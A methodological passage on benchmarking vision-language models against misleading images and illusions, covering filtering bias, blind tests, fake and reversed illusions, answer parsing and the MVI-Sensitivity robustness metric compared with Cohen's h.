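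The removed pairs were probably easy, since two models that were guessing would get all four answers right in only (1/4)⁴ = 0.4% of cases. It also makes sense to spend less time on questions nearly every model gets right. But the remaining pairs no longer represent the misleading images the collectors found, and the filter lowers accuracy and can inflate the relative drop.

The filter also treats models unequally. It always keeps a pair that either small model gets wrong, but it may remove a pair that both get right, even if every other model gets it wrong. Chen and colleagues later tested the same two models and larger ones from the same families, which may share some of the small models' weaknesses. The two small models' scores are the least trustworthy because the filter used their answers.

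IllusionVQA has a similar problem because GPT-4V helped to select its images. GPT-4V scored 63% on illusions that it had previously failed to describe, and it would probably do better on illusions in general. It still scored higher than the other models in the main comparison, so the filter evidently didn't cancel its advantage.

Testers could make a simple improvement by publishing the easy pairs as a separate set. If that isn't possible, they should mark the easy pairs that remain and say what share they kept. If they kept one in four, for example, each remaining easy pair can count four times in an estimate for the original collection.

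### Arrows and labels

In a scene with several similar objects, the model needs to know which one the question is about. An arrow or label drawn on the image can identify the object, but Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025) found in *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* that such marks can change the results considerably.

Feng and colleagues gave nine VLMs two tasks. In one, the model had to say which of two marked points in an image was closer to the camera. In the other, it had to find the point in a second image that corresponded to a marked point in the first. For the markers, they tried 16 alternatives to a small red circle with a label above it, varying the colour, shape, size and label position. The marker's style changed accuracy by up to 21% on the same images and questions. No style was best for every model. Llama 4 Scout judged depth better than Gemini 2.5 Flash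 when the markers were red, but worse when they were blue.

Feng and colleagues used a paired bootstrap to test whether differences in accuracy between marker styles could be due to chance. They drew a random sample of the questions with replacement, so that some appeared several times and others not at all, and calculated the difference in accuracy between two styles on that sample. They repeated this many times. If the middle 95% of the differences doesn't include zero, the marker probably has a real effect. Both styles are tested on the same questions, so the difference can't come from one style getting harder questions. Most styles had a significant effect on at least one model.

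Both of these tasks depend entirely on the markers, so the effect may be smaller in a test where an arrow only singles out an object. Using the same arrow in both images of a pair only partly solves the problem, because an arrow that points to someone's reflection may draw attention to the mirror's frame and make the misleading image easier, while the arrow in the normal image has no such benefit. On the plastic table top, a badly placed label could cover the peeling corner that reveals the material.

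A short description in the question is usually better than a marker on the image. Liu and colleagues refer to objects with phrases that average 2.1 words, such as "statue on the right". They prefer position to appearance because a detailed description could reveal what the hidden part looks like. Misleading images have the same problem, since a question about "the wooden table" would suggest the wrong material. If a description would be too clumsy, the tester can run the test with several marker styles and report how much the scores vary.

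Feng and colleagues also found that JPEG compression, even at levels people can't notice, changed results on the tasks with markers but had no significant effect on more conventional tests. Still, saving both images of a pair at the same compression level is an easy precaution.

### What the human baseline shows

In Chen and colleagues' human study, four students answered all 1,248 questions, with five seconds for each. They got 98.24% of the misleading images right, or about eleven errors in 624. This is good evidence that the images contain enough information to answer the questions and that the answer key is mostly correct. It also suggests that the misleading cues don't fool people for long.

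People don't always do this well on illusions. Shahgir and colleagues' three evaluators took an average of 15 seconds per question, but their majority vote was right on only 63% of the size illusions and 61% of the colour illusions. The questions may still be sound, because two lines can be the same length even if everyone sees one as longer. MVI-Bench probably has few illusions that keep fooling people in this way. Even if all eleven errors had been among the 100 misleading images in its visual illusion category, people would still have got 89% of them right.

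Four students are too small and unrepresentative a group to show how people in general would do. The study also doesn't show whether the images misled the students at first, because five seconds is long enough to see mushrooms, notice the legs and change one's mind. Measuring first impressions would require showing each image for only a fraction of a second.

Pairs also complicate human studies. Someone who has just seen a room without a mirror may notice the mirror immediately when the room appears again, whereas a model normally receives each image without any memory of the other. It is better to show each person only one image from each pair and show the other image to a second group. Several people should answer each question so that the tester can see whether they agree. Liu and colleagues gave three volunteers 500 different questions each, which limited fatigue but left only one human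 answer per question.

The best of the 18 models that Chen and colleagues tested, all released by September 2025, got 63.78% of the misleading images right. The filter exaggerates the gap between this score and the human score, because it removed pairs that models, not people, had found easy. But it can't explain the whole gap, because even if this model had answered all 165 removed pairs correctly, its accuracy would have been only about 71%.

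## Checking that the answer comes from the image

A matched pair shows how much a misleading cue changes accuracy, but not how the model reached its answers. The model may have guessed from the wording of the question, or recognised a famous picture and repeated what people usually say about it. Either answer can be right or wrong without depending on what this particular image shows.

VIA-Bench includes a clear case of models guessing from a question's wording. Hou and colleagues gathered illusions and anomalies from websites and existing datasets and wrote 1,004 multiple-choice questions about them. They shuffled the options and randomly reversed some yes/no questions to make the questions hard to answer without looking at the image. People averaged 93.30%, while the best of more than 20 models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 69.23%.

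### Asking without the image

In a blind test, the model gets the questions without the images. Hou and colleagues gave one to GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, with these results:

| Class | Random guessing | GPT-4-Turbo without images | People with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion illusions | 32.69% | 87.95% | 100.00% |
| Geometric and spatial illusions | 29.63% | 61.11% | 98.75% |
| Gestalt illusions | 23.08% | 35.04% | 96.58% |
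| Colour illusions | 28.36% | 25.87% | 85.57% |
| General illusions | 32.56% | 24.81% | 91.47% |
| Anomalies | 28.45% | 2.85% | 87.45% |
| Average | 29.13% | 39.61% | 93.30% |

Hou and colleagues give "Is the image moving or pulsing?" as an example of a motion question. A still image never moves, so the answer is always no. Reversing the question doesn't help, because a model that knows this can answer "Is the image still?" just as easily. A model can probably guess the answers to the geometric questions in a similar way. If someone asks whether two line segments are equal, they may well be showing an illusion in which equal segments look unequal.

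On anomalies, GPT-4-Turbo did far worse than random guessing. Without an image, it may have guessed the obvious answer, such as five fingers for a hand, which is usually wrong in this class. It may also have chosen "Not Sure", which was a reasonable option on every question but never the correct one. The score alone doesn't show how often it did each.

The motion questions also distort the ranking of models that were given the images. OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 55.19% on the whole test and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 55.01%. Without the motion class, o4-mini's average falls to about 47% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rises to 57%. Six of the 23 entries for models that received images scored below GPT-4-Turbo, which received none, on the whole test. Without the motion class, GPT-4-Turbo's average is 30%, close to chance, and all six score higher.

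### How to run a blind test

Leaving out the image without comment reveals more questions that models can answer without looking than telling them it is missing and asking for a guess. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Mirage*. GPT-5.1 often answered as though it had an image when they silently left it out, but its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they compared when they admitted that there was no image and asked it to guess. They suspect that a model that behaves as if it had an image draws on hidden patterns in the questions, but they didn't examine its internal workings, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

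With that version, four leading models kept on average 70–80% of their normal accuracy on six widely used benchmarks. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence of good vision, although a model that can answer a question without the image may still use the image when there is one.

It is best to give the blind test to every model in the comparison, because models differ in what they know and how they guess. For 46.1% of the questions in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. The images raised accuracy by 77.3 percentage points in one of the ten subject areas and by only 1.2 points in another, so an average across areas can hide one where the images hardly matter.

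The next step is to decide what to do with the questions that models answer correctly without the image. Asadi and colleagues remove a question if any of the models under comparison gets it right blind. On three benchmarks, this left only 23–26% of the questions. Part of that loss is luck. If three models guess independently at a question with four options, the chance that at least one is right is

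1 − (3/4)³ = 58%

So the filter would remove more than half of even a sound test. It removed 75% of MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions that Asadi and colleagues describe as having four options each.

The filter also skews the remaining set toward questions whose wording leads models to a wrong guess. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after filtering, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. Asadi and colleagues warn against reading the filtered scores as absolute measures. A gentler method is to ask each question ten or twenty times without the image, shuffling the options each time, and to rewrite or remove only those that a model gets right much more often than chance.

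Matched pairs offer some protection, because both images share a question and a model without them can't tell which one it should be looking at. If both images have the same correct answer, clues in the text raise accuracy on both and hide part of the harm. Suppose a model can answer 30% of the questions from the text and gets 80% of the rest right on normal images and 50% on misleading ones:

Acc_n = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 86%

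Acc_m = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65%

The drop is 21 percentage points overall and 30 points on the questions that require the image. If the two images have different correct answers, clues in the text that favour the normal image's answer can cause a drop on their own.

A blind test removes the whole image, so it can't show whether the model used the relevant part of it. The Visual Sensitivity Index from *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) refines this test by measuring how much the model's answer probabilities change when only that part is blurred.

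### Illusions that aren't there

A model can pass a blind test and still answer from memory, because the image may trigger a memorised answer. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because small circles surround one and large circles surround the other. A model that recognises the figure can say that the circles are equal without comparing them, using the image only to identify the illusion.

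Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, tested this by changing ten famous illusions so that they no longer deceive anyone, and called the results illusion-illusions. In one, the circles that usually only seem to differ in size really do differ. In another, the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit is just a duck. He also made plainer control images for nearly all ten and showed all the images to eight models.

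GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro recognised the real illusions but also called most of the altered pictures illusions. When Ullman put the words "In the following visual illusion" before the question, they called all or nearly all of the altered pictures illusions. They also described some of the control images as illusions. The other five models made fewer errors of this kind, but their scores were close to those of a model that gives the same answer to every version of a picture.

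Ullman tested each model on only ten altered pictures, scored the free-text answers himself, and had no human participants. Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) addressed these weaknesses in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features* with multiple-choice questions and 52 human participants. Their final set has 112 images of 14 illusions: 28 genuine illusions, 28 fake ones and 56 control images. A fake Ebbinghaus figure still has the surrounding circles, but one of the central circles really is larger. The control images leave out the elements that cause the illusion (the inducers), such as the surrounding circles in the Ebbinghaus figure.

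Each image came with two questions, such as "Which red circle is bigger?" and "Which red circle appears bigger?" The correct answers differ for genuine illusions and agree for fake ones. Shinozaki and colleagues used the participants' most common answers as a human baseline and to check that the drawings worked as intended. They dropped their version of the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make two equal lines look unequal, because only 28.9% of participants saw a difference.

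The table shows how often the models and the participants got both questions right. For each model, the last two rows include only images whose genuine counterpart the model had answered correctly (21 for GPT-4o and 17 for Claude 3.5).

| Images | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine illusions | 75.0% | 60.7% | 62.5% |
| Matching fake illusions | 14.3% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| The fake illusions without their inducers | 52.4% | 11.8% | 100.0% |

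GPT-4o's answers on the fake illusions show that it usually didn't compare the circles at all, although on genuine illusions alone it seems to interpret the pictures better than people do. In 81% of the fake illusions, it was right about how the circles appear but wrong about their actual sizes, typically because it answered that they were the same size. Removing the inducers improved its answers considerably, as we would expect if the inducers had triggered recall of the illusion.

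Claude 3.5 made nearly as many errors without the inducers, so memory of the illusion is a poor explanation for them. A bias toward answering "the same" would fit better, and Shinozaki and colleagues mention it as one possible explanation. Claude got 75% right on the control images for the genuine illusions, where "the same" is generally the correct answer. Without the control images, Claude's errors would have looked just like GPT-4o's.

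Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, repeated the idea with 27 illusions and 15 newer models. For each image, they asked whether two things are the same and whether they are different, and counted the image as correct only if the model got both questions right. This precaution is useful because Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the smallest model in the study, gave the same reply to both questions 47% of the time, so at least one of its answers was wrong whatever the image showed.

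GPT-5 answered 91.72% of the original illusions correctly, but only 4.45% of the versions altered to make the opposite answer correct. Without the inducers (the parts of a figure that create the illusion), the same change lowered its accuracy from 96.55% to 52.24%. The most likely reason for the larger drop with inducers is that GPT-5 remembered the original illusions. Memory isn't the whole explanation, though, because GPT-5 also failed on nearly half of the altered pictures without inducers, which contain no famous illusion to remember.

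Accuracy on original and altered images should always be reported separately, because the average can hide whether a model is repeating the textbook answer. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both averaged 48.09% across original and altered illusions. GPT-5 nearly always gave the textbook answer, while Claude Haiku 4.5 was about equally unreliable on both versions, getting 45.52% of the originals and 50.66% of the altered ones right. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports a similar average of 50.87% for five models on six illusions, although 78% of their answers to the altered versions were the well-known but false ones.

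The problem extends beyond illusions. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a test with 197 pairs of images. Each pair had a normal image and a version edited to change a familiar number, such as how many legs an animal has. A small Qwen model counted correctly in 138 of the normal images but in only six of the edited ones. In 131 of the 138 pairs where it got the normal image right, it gave the same number for the edited one. Asking it to "count the legs" instead of asking how many there were made little difference.

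The photographic counterpart of a fake illusion is a scene that looks like a known trick but isn't one. For example, six real people could sit in a café with a mirror that reflects none of them, or a real truck could stand in front of a billboard that shows a truck. A model that has learnt to halve the count whenever there is a mirror, or to treat any truck near a billboard as part of the picture, would do well on ordinary misleading images but fail on these.

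### Reversing the illusion

Watanabe's 2026 preprint goes further in separating a model's memory of a figure from the effect of the figure's details. He drew each of his 25 illusions in three versions. The normal version shows the illusion. The reversed version rearranges the inducers, the parts of the figure that cause the illusion, which reverses the illusory answer in 13 of the illusions. The control version has no working inducers. He drew each version four times with different colours, sizes and positions, for a total of 300 new images.

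In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines end in fins. The line whose fins spread outwards looks longer than the one whose fins fold back over it. The reversed version swaps the fins, and the control version has none. Watanabe asked about this and every other figure in eight ways:

1. A false fact: the prompt claims that the line that normally looks shorter is slightly longer, then asks which line looks longer.
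2. Neutral: it only asks which line looks longer.
3. A warning: it also tells the model not to let appearances fool it.
4. The physical fact: "Which line is actually longer?"
5. Illusion: it tells the model that the figure is an illusion.
6. Kind: it adds that the illusion is one of length.
7. Name: it names the Müller-Lyer illusion.
8. The truth: it states that the lines are the same length, then asks which one looks longer.

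All of these except the fourth ask how the picture looks. Watanabe tested two models from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, each with thinking mode off and on. In thinking mode, a model can write intermediate reasoning before it answers. He phrased each of the eight wordings in three ways and asked every question 16 times:

300 images × 8 wordings × 3 phrasings × 16 repetitions × 4 settings = 460,800 answers

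Counting illusion answers isn't enough, since a model might simply like the word "top". For the 13 illusions with two sides to choose from, Watanabe therefore calculates D, the share of side answers that follow the illusion:

D = illusion-side answers / (illusion-side answers + other-side answers)

He pools the normal and reversed images, leaves out the answer "same", and calculates D as the share of the remaining answers that name the line that should look longer. For the Müller-Lyer illusion, each combination of wording and setting has 384 answers about these images. If 84 of them are "same", 240 name the line that should look longer and 60 name the other, then D = 240/300 = 0.8. A model that always says "top" names the line that should look longer on the normal images and the other line on the reversed ones, or the other way round, so its D is 0.5, which means the fins have no effect on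 which side it picks.

Sonnet's actual D for the Müller-Lyer illusion was 1.00, with and without thinking, both for the neutral question and after the prompt stated the truth. Its side answers switched whenever the fins did. On the control images, the models almost always said that the lines looked the same. Memory of the figure as a whole can't explain this switching, because the normal and reversed versions are the same famous figure, so Sonnet must have used the direction of the fins. Haiku without thinking showed no sign of following the fins, with a D of 0.47 for the neutral question and 0.41 after the prompt stated the truth.

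D doesn't measure how often a model names a side. If the model answers "same" 99 times and names the illusion side once, D is 1. Watanabe therefore counts an effect as driven by the image only if at least 10% of the answers name a side and the 95% confidence interval for D is above 0.5.

The other 12 illusions have yes/no questions, and reversing them doesn't change the expected answer. For these, he compares illusion images with control images:

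Δ = share of illusion answers on normal and reversed images − share on control images

A Δ of 1 means the model always reports the illusion when its cause is present and never when the cause is absent. Sonnet without thinking reached this value on the neutral question about the Hering illusion, in which a fan of lines makes two straight lines look curved.

The Kanizsa triangle gave a very different result. It consists of three black discs with a wedge missing from each. The gaps face inwards and look like the corners of a white triangle that nobody has drawn. In the control version they face outwards, and people see no triangle. Yet the models reported one on 90–100% of the control images. For Sonnet with thinking, Δ on the neutral question was −0.45, so it must have reported a triangle on only about half of the real Kanizsa figures:

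Δ ≈ 0.50 − 0.95 = −0.45

The discs alone seem to have reminded the models of the triangle. In a check before the main experiment, summaries of the models' thinking mentioned the illusion and its "typical" answer. Without the control images, a tester would have counted those triangle answers as evidence that the models see the illusion. But Δ can be low even when the image has an effect. If a model says "yes" to every control image, Δ can't rise above zero, however strongly the real figure affects the model. A better control for the Kanizsa triangle would look less like the original.

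### Asking what is and what looks

The most striking result concerns the wording of the question. The table shows how often the models gave the illusion answer when Watanabe asked for the physical fact, and how often they did so when he stated the truth but asked how the picture looks. The last two columns also use the second wording.

| Setting | Illusion answers, physical fact | Illusion answers, looks after the truth | Average D | Illusions with an effect driven by the image |
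|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, thinking off | 13% | 71% | 0.55 | 6 of 25 |
| Haiku, thinking on | 3% | 81% | 0.77 | 14 of 25 |
| Sonnet, thinking off | 0.4% | 89% | 0.81 | 13 of 25 |
| Sonnet, thinking on | 0.6% | 87% | 0.85 | 16 of 25 |

The models rarely gave the illusion answer when asked what is physically true, but they usually gave it when asked how the picture looks, even if the prompt had just told them the truth. Only the warning reduced illusion answers to questions about appearance; telling the models that the figure was an illusion, or giving its kind or name, did not help.

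People also continue to see the Müller-Lyer lines as unequal after measuring them, so the models' answers resemble human ones. This resemblance doesn't show that one line looks longer to the models. They could instead identify which way the fins point and apply what they have learnt about how people describe such lines. Watanabe says he can't distinguish these explanations from his data.

The low figures for the physical fact also don't establish that the models' answers came from the image. On the two-sided illusion images, the correct answer to the physical question was always "same", so a model that remembers that the lines in such figures are equal would also do very well. In some of the control images, one line really was 10% longer, or one disc was larger. Three of the four settings chose the correct side in at least 99% of these cases, and Haiku without thinking did so in 77%. This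 shows that the models could generally detect a difference of this size when there were no inducers. To rule out recall, Watanabe would need fake illusions like those of Shinozaki and colleagues, with the fins in place and one line actually longer.

The false fact tested whether the models simply follow the prompt. On control images, Sonnet mostly named the side that the prompt had falsely called larger. On illusion images, where the false claim always contradicted the illusion, the answers that named a side mostly followed the illusion, with a D of 0.81–0.87. This suggests that the image can outweigh a statement that Sonnet otherwise tends to follow. Haiku without thinking tended to choose the side that the prompt had not named even on control images, apparently because it treated the phrase "even so" as a hint. That habit alone produces the illusion answer on illusion images, so Haiku's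 results there need a different reading.

Watanabe tested two models from one developer, so other companies' models may respond differently to the same wordings. He collected no human data and took the expected direction of each illusion from earlier research, but some of his drawings may affect people less strongly or in a different way. He also allowed only one-word answers, so a model could not answer "the top line looks longer, but both are the same." Free answers might have shown that a model could identify both the illusion and the true lengths.

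Even so, the difference between the wordings is too large for a tester to treat "is" and "looks" as interchangeable. For the misleading stools, "mushrooms" is a correct answer to "What do the things on the floor look like?" but an error if the question is "What is standing on the floor?" "How many people can you see?" is ambiguous in a room with a mirror, because reflections can count as people you see. "How many people are in the room?" is clearer. Some of the models that did badly on VIA-Bench's motion class may also have been describing how the pattern looks. InternVL3.5-38B without thinking got only 4.49% of those questions right, and many people would say "yes, it is pulsing" about such an image.

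The word "actually" is another problem because it hints that appearances are misleading. Watanabe's physical question contains it, and none of his examples is simply "Which line is longer?", so we don't know how much of the improvement comes from asking about facts and how much from the hint. In a test of misleading images, it seems best to use a plain "is" in the main question and the same wording for the normal image. The tester can ask about appearance in a separate conversation. A model that answers "stools" to one question and "mushrooms" to the other has probably recognized both the object and what it resembles.

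The question should also specify whether it is about the picture or the scene it shows. Shinozaki and colleagues criticise an IllusionVQA item with several cars that take up equal areas of the image but seem to stand at different distances. The answer marked correct is that the cars are the same size. But if the picture showed a real street, the farthest car would have to be the largest, so a model that gives that answer has interpreted the scene well.

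Telling a model to ignore what it knows isn't a safe way to avoid these problems. When Sun and colleagues tried this on size illusions, GPT-5's accuracy rose by 64 percentage points on the altered images but fell by 84 points on the originals. They conclude that GPT-5 can analyse the image once the instruction suppresses its memory. But if it had compared the sizes carefully, it should have stayed accurate on the originals too. It may instead have switched from usually answering "same" to usually answering "different".

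### A checklist of controls

The blind test takes the least work of the controls because it needs no new images, so it is worth running before anyone starts editing. The table shows the controls applied to a photograph of three people beside a mirror, with the question "How many people are in the room?" and "six" as the distractor.

| Control | Example | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Blind test with every model, without saying that the image is missing | Send only the question and options | The wording gives the answer away |
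| Normal image with the same answer | Three people beside a plain wall | The model can't count people in this kind of scene |
| Plain image with a different answer | Six people beside a plain wall | The model always says "three" |
| False trick | Six people and a mirror that reflects nobody | The model recognises the trick and assumes the usual solution |
| Reversed cue, where possible | Move the mirror so that it doubles only one person, and offer "four" as well as "six" | The model picks the distractor out of habit, whatever the mirror shows |
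| Opposite questions | "Are there more than three people?" and "Are there three people or fewer?" | The model prefers "yes" or "no" |
| Shuffled options | Move "three" from A to C | The model prefers a letter or position |
| Separate question about appearance | "How many people does the room seem to contain?" | The model took a question about facts as one about appearance |
| New, unpublished photographs | Take the picture instead of downloading it | The model remembers the picture or its caption |

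## Measuring robustness by the relative drop in accuracy

Even with good images and controls, a tester has to find the answer in each of thousands of replies, then combine the accuracies on normal and misleading images into a measure of robustness. How the tester does either step can change which model looks best.

### From replies to accuracy

VLMs reply in text, so a program has to work out which option they chose. Hou and colleagues asked for a final answer in a format such as "Answer: [B]" and scored the replies in two ways. The first was pattern matching, in which a program searches the reply for a letter in one of ten formats. The second used a judge model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, to read the reply and report the letter.

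Pattern matching and the judge give nearly the same score for most models, but not for Gemini 3 Pro. On motion illusions, it scored 69.87% by pattern matching and 99.36% by the judge. Its published score of 69.23% on the whole test is the average of 64.75% by pattern matching and 73.70% by the judge. It ranks first among the models by either method, but it is behind people by 29 points with pattern matching and 20 with the judge.

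The patterns may be the cause. One of them matches any A, B, C or D that stands alone, and it comes before more specific ones such as "answer is B". Because "A" is also an English word, if the program tries the patterns in order and takes the first match, it will record the answer to "A still image can't move, so the answer is B" as A.

The judge can also make mistakes. Its prompt contains the model's reply but not the question or the options, and one example in the prompt treats "I'm not sure" as answer D. This is only right if "Not Sure" is option D, and Hou and colleagues randomised the order of the options. The judge also doesn't always give higher scores than pattern matching. On colour illusions, InternVL3.5-8B with thinking scored 33.13% under pattern matching and 20.70% under the judge.

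The safest approach is to ask for a single letter, keep all the replies and read the ones on which the two methods disagree. It also helps to count missing answers separately. Hou and colleagues scored a question as wrong if the model's output was so long that the service returned nothing, but a missing answer is weak evidence about the model's vision.

Temperature is a setting that controls how much a model's replies vary. If z_i is the model's score for option i, the probability of choosing it at temperature T is

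p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

When two options' scores differ by 1, the model picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at a temperature of T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5. As T approaches 0, this probability approaches 100%, however small the difference in scores. Chen and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for closed models and had open models always choose the most likely token, which is equivalent.

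Hou and colleagues mostly used a temperature of 0.8 and averaged five runs. OpenAI's o3 scored between 30.77% and 40.17% on gestalt illusions across runs, or 36 to 47 of 117 questions, so a single run could have produced either figure. Temperature mattered less. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average on anomalies, scored by pattern matching, stayed between 40.4% and 40.9% at temperatures of 0.1, 0.8 and 1.5.

MVI-Bench results are still partly random at a temperature of 0, because Chen and colleagues shuffle the options at every query. If a model tends to answer A when it is unsure, and "three" is option A for the normal image but C for the misleading one, the shuffle alone can produce a difference within the pair. Such differences average out over many pairs but add noise. It would be better to use the same order for both images and repeat each question four times, with the correct answer in each position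 once. This would take 4,992 queries instead of 1,248.

### Calculating MVI-Sensitivity

Chen and colleagues measure robustness by the share of its normal accuracy that a model loses on misleading images:

MVI-Sensitivity = |Acc_n − Acc_m| / Acc_n

A lower value means that the model is more robust. The published percentages imply that the six categories have 105, 107, 103, 104, 105 and 100 pairs, so we can recover the number of correct answers. For GPT-5 Chat, in the order in which the categories appear in the taxonomy:

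Normal: 88 + 90 + 87 + 89 + 73 + 90 = 517 of 624, or 82.9%

Misleading: 74 + 75 + 61 + 73 + 54 + 61 = 398 of 624, or 63.8%

MVI-Sensitivity = (517 − 398) / 517 = 23.0%

This matches the published value. The same results can seem milder or more alarming depending on how they are reported. GPT-5 Chat's accuracy fell by 19 percentage points, which is 23% of its normal accuracy, and its errors more than doubled, from 107 to 226. Someone who has to deal with the errors may care most about that increase.

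The calculation doesn't work out for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its published MVI-Sensitivity is 22.00%, but its results in the six categories add up to about 524 correct answers on normal images and 390 on misleading ones:

(524 − 390) / 524 = 25.6%

The 390 correct answers agree with its published accuracy of 62.50% on misleading images, so the mistake is probably in the sensitivity. Averaging the six category sensitivities gives 25.2%, which doesn't match 22% either. The material category is slightly uncertain because the published 81.00% and 66.00% don't correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 103, but using those percentages directly changes the result by less than 0.1 points.

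The version of the paper with the ICML 2026 proceedings notice still has 22.00%. The correction would move Gemini 2.5 Pro from second place, behind GPT-4.1 (20.80%), to third, behind GPT-5 Chat. The text also contains a smaller error. It gives 32.38% for the open model Qwen2-VL-72B, while the table gives 31.52%, which the model's category results support.

MVI-Sensitivity is also easy to misread, because its denominator includes only the normal images that a model got right. Molmo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, went from about 458 correct answers on normal images to 235 on misleading ones, a net loss of 223. This gives it an MVI-Sensitivity of 48.69%, which Chen and colleagues take to mean that misleading cues affect nearly half of its responses, but the net loss is 36% of the 624 pairs. The cues may have affected more than 223 answers, since some pairs may have changed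 from wrong to right and cancelled out part of the loss.

### Earlier uses of the ratio

Researchers had already used this ratio to test language models without images. *PromptRobust* (2023), originally called PromptBench, introduced it as the performance drop rate. Its authors altered the instructions that language models received by adding typos, replacing words with similar ones, appending irrelevant sentences or imitating the phrasing of non-native speakers. They then calculated

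performance drop rate = 1 − score with altered instructions / score with original instructions

If the scores are accuracies, the drop rate equals (Acc_n − Acc_m) / Acc_n, which is the same as MVI-Sensitivity except that it keeps the sign. The average drop rate ranged from 8% for GPT-4 and Google's UL2 to 69% for Vicuna, an open model.

*PromptRobust* had a good reason to use a relative measure, because its 13 datasets were scored in different ways. These included accuracy for classification and BLEU, which measures how much a translation overlaps with a reference translation. A drop of five points doesn't mean the same thing on both scales. This reason is weaker for MVI-Bench, where every score is an accuracy on questions with four options. The remaining argument for a relative measure is that models have different normal accuracies, and a model that starts at 90% can lose more points than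 one that starts at 60%.

Later work adopted the ratio for other purposes. *Robustness Over Time* (2023) used it to compare successive versions of language models, and *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025) used it to compare methods of making models more robust. *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2023) lists it alongside the attack success rate, which, much like Dang and colleagues' misleading rate, is based on whether individual correct answers become wrong.

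The ratio has one advantage that is easy to overlook. Suppose a program fails to recognise 10% of a model's correct answers, whichever image they are about. Both accuracies then fall by a tenth, but the ratio stays the same:

(0.9 Acc_n − 0.9 Acc_m) / (0.9 Acc_n) = (Acc_n − Acc_m) / Acc_n

The drop in percentage points, by contrast, would look a tenth smaller than it is. The relative drop is also distorted if the program misses more answers on one kind of image than on the other, which could easily happen if models write longer replies about misleading images.

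### Drops, gains and the absolute value

Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, criticise the performance drop rate for treating gains and losses differently. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 gives a drop rate of 0.875, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 gives −7. A few large gains can therefore dominate an average. In an extreme example, *PromptRobust* tested Vicuna on prompts designed to fool another model, T5-large. For one kind of attack, the average drop rate was −1.39, as if the attack had more than doubled Vicuna's performance. The standard deviation was 5.67, so the average probably reflects a few cases in which Vicuna had scored close to zero with the original instructions.

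The ratio is also undefined if the original score is zero and the new one isn't. This is a serious problem for Ackerman and colleagues because they calculate a value for every question, and a model scores zero when it gets the original question wrong. It hardly matters for MVI-Sensitivity, which uses the accuracy on a whole category. No model's normal accuracy is below 57.14% in any category of MVI-Bench.

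The absolute value in MVI-Sensitivity creates a different problem, because a model that does better on misleading images gets the same score as one that does equally much worse. This doesn't affect the 18 models in the main comparison, which all did worse on misleading images in every category. But it makes the human result ambiguous. People got 98.24% of the misleading images right and had an MVI-Sensitivity of 1.63%. Their accuracy on normal images could therefore have been either

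98.24% / (1 − 0.0163) = 99.9% or 98.24% / (1 + 0.0163) = 96.7%

The first is much more likely, but the sign would have settled it.

The absolute value also makes robust models look slightly sensitive. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 80% on both kinds of image in a category with 105 pairs, and its errors on the two images are unrelated. Its measured accuracies will still differ by chance, with a standard deviation of

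√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 105) = 5.5 percentage points

The average absolute difference is about 4.4 points, so the model would get an average MVI-Sensitivity of 5.5% even though the cues have no effect on it. There is no good reason to drop the sign, and if it were kept, the chance differences would average out to zero.

Even a signed drop can hide many changes that cancel out. Ackerman and colleagues asked Llama2-chat, an open language model, whether the derivative of a continuous function is always continuous. It answered wrongly, then correctly when they put the same question in capitals. Across their datasets, the average change in either direction was often several times as large as the net change. A tester has to look at the outcome of each pair to find these changes.

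### When the better model looks less robust

The most serious problem with MVI-Sensitivity is that a model can score better by doing worse on normal images. In the occlusion category, Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Flash on both normal and misleading images, but it has the higher sensitivity. Molmo-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B were equally accurate on misleading images, but Qwen appears much less robust because it was more accurate on normal ones.

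The table gives these results, along with two alternatives to MVI-Sensitivity. One corrects for guessing, as explained below. The other is Cohen's h, which Ackerman and colleagues recommend:

h = 2 arcsin(√Acc_m) − 2 arcsin(√Acc_n)

Here the accuracies are fractions between 0 and 1. Cohen's h is negative if the model does worse on misleading images, and swapping the two accuracies changes only the sign. Cohen's h gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%. For example, a rise from 85% to 95% gives an h of 0.34, while a rise from 50% to 60% gives 0.20. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

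| Model, occlusion category | Acc_n | Acc_m | Drop in points | MVI-Sensitivity | Corrected for guessing | Cohen's h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.95% | 55.23% | 5.7 | 9.4% | 15.9% | −0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.10% | 65.71% | 12.4 | 15.9% | 23.3% | −0.28 |
| Molmo-7B | 62.86% | 48.57% | 14.3 | 22.7% | 37.7% | −0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80.95% | 48.57% | 32.4 | 40.0% | 57.9% | −0.70 |

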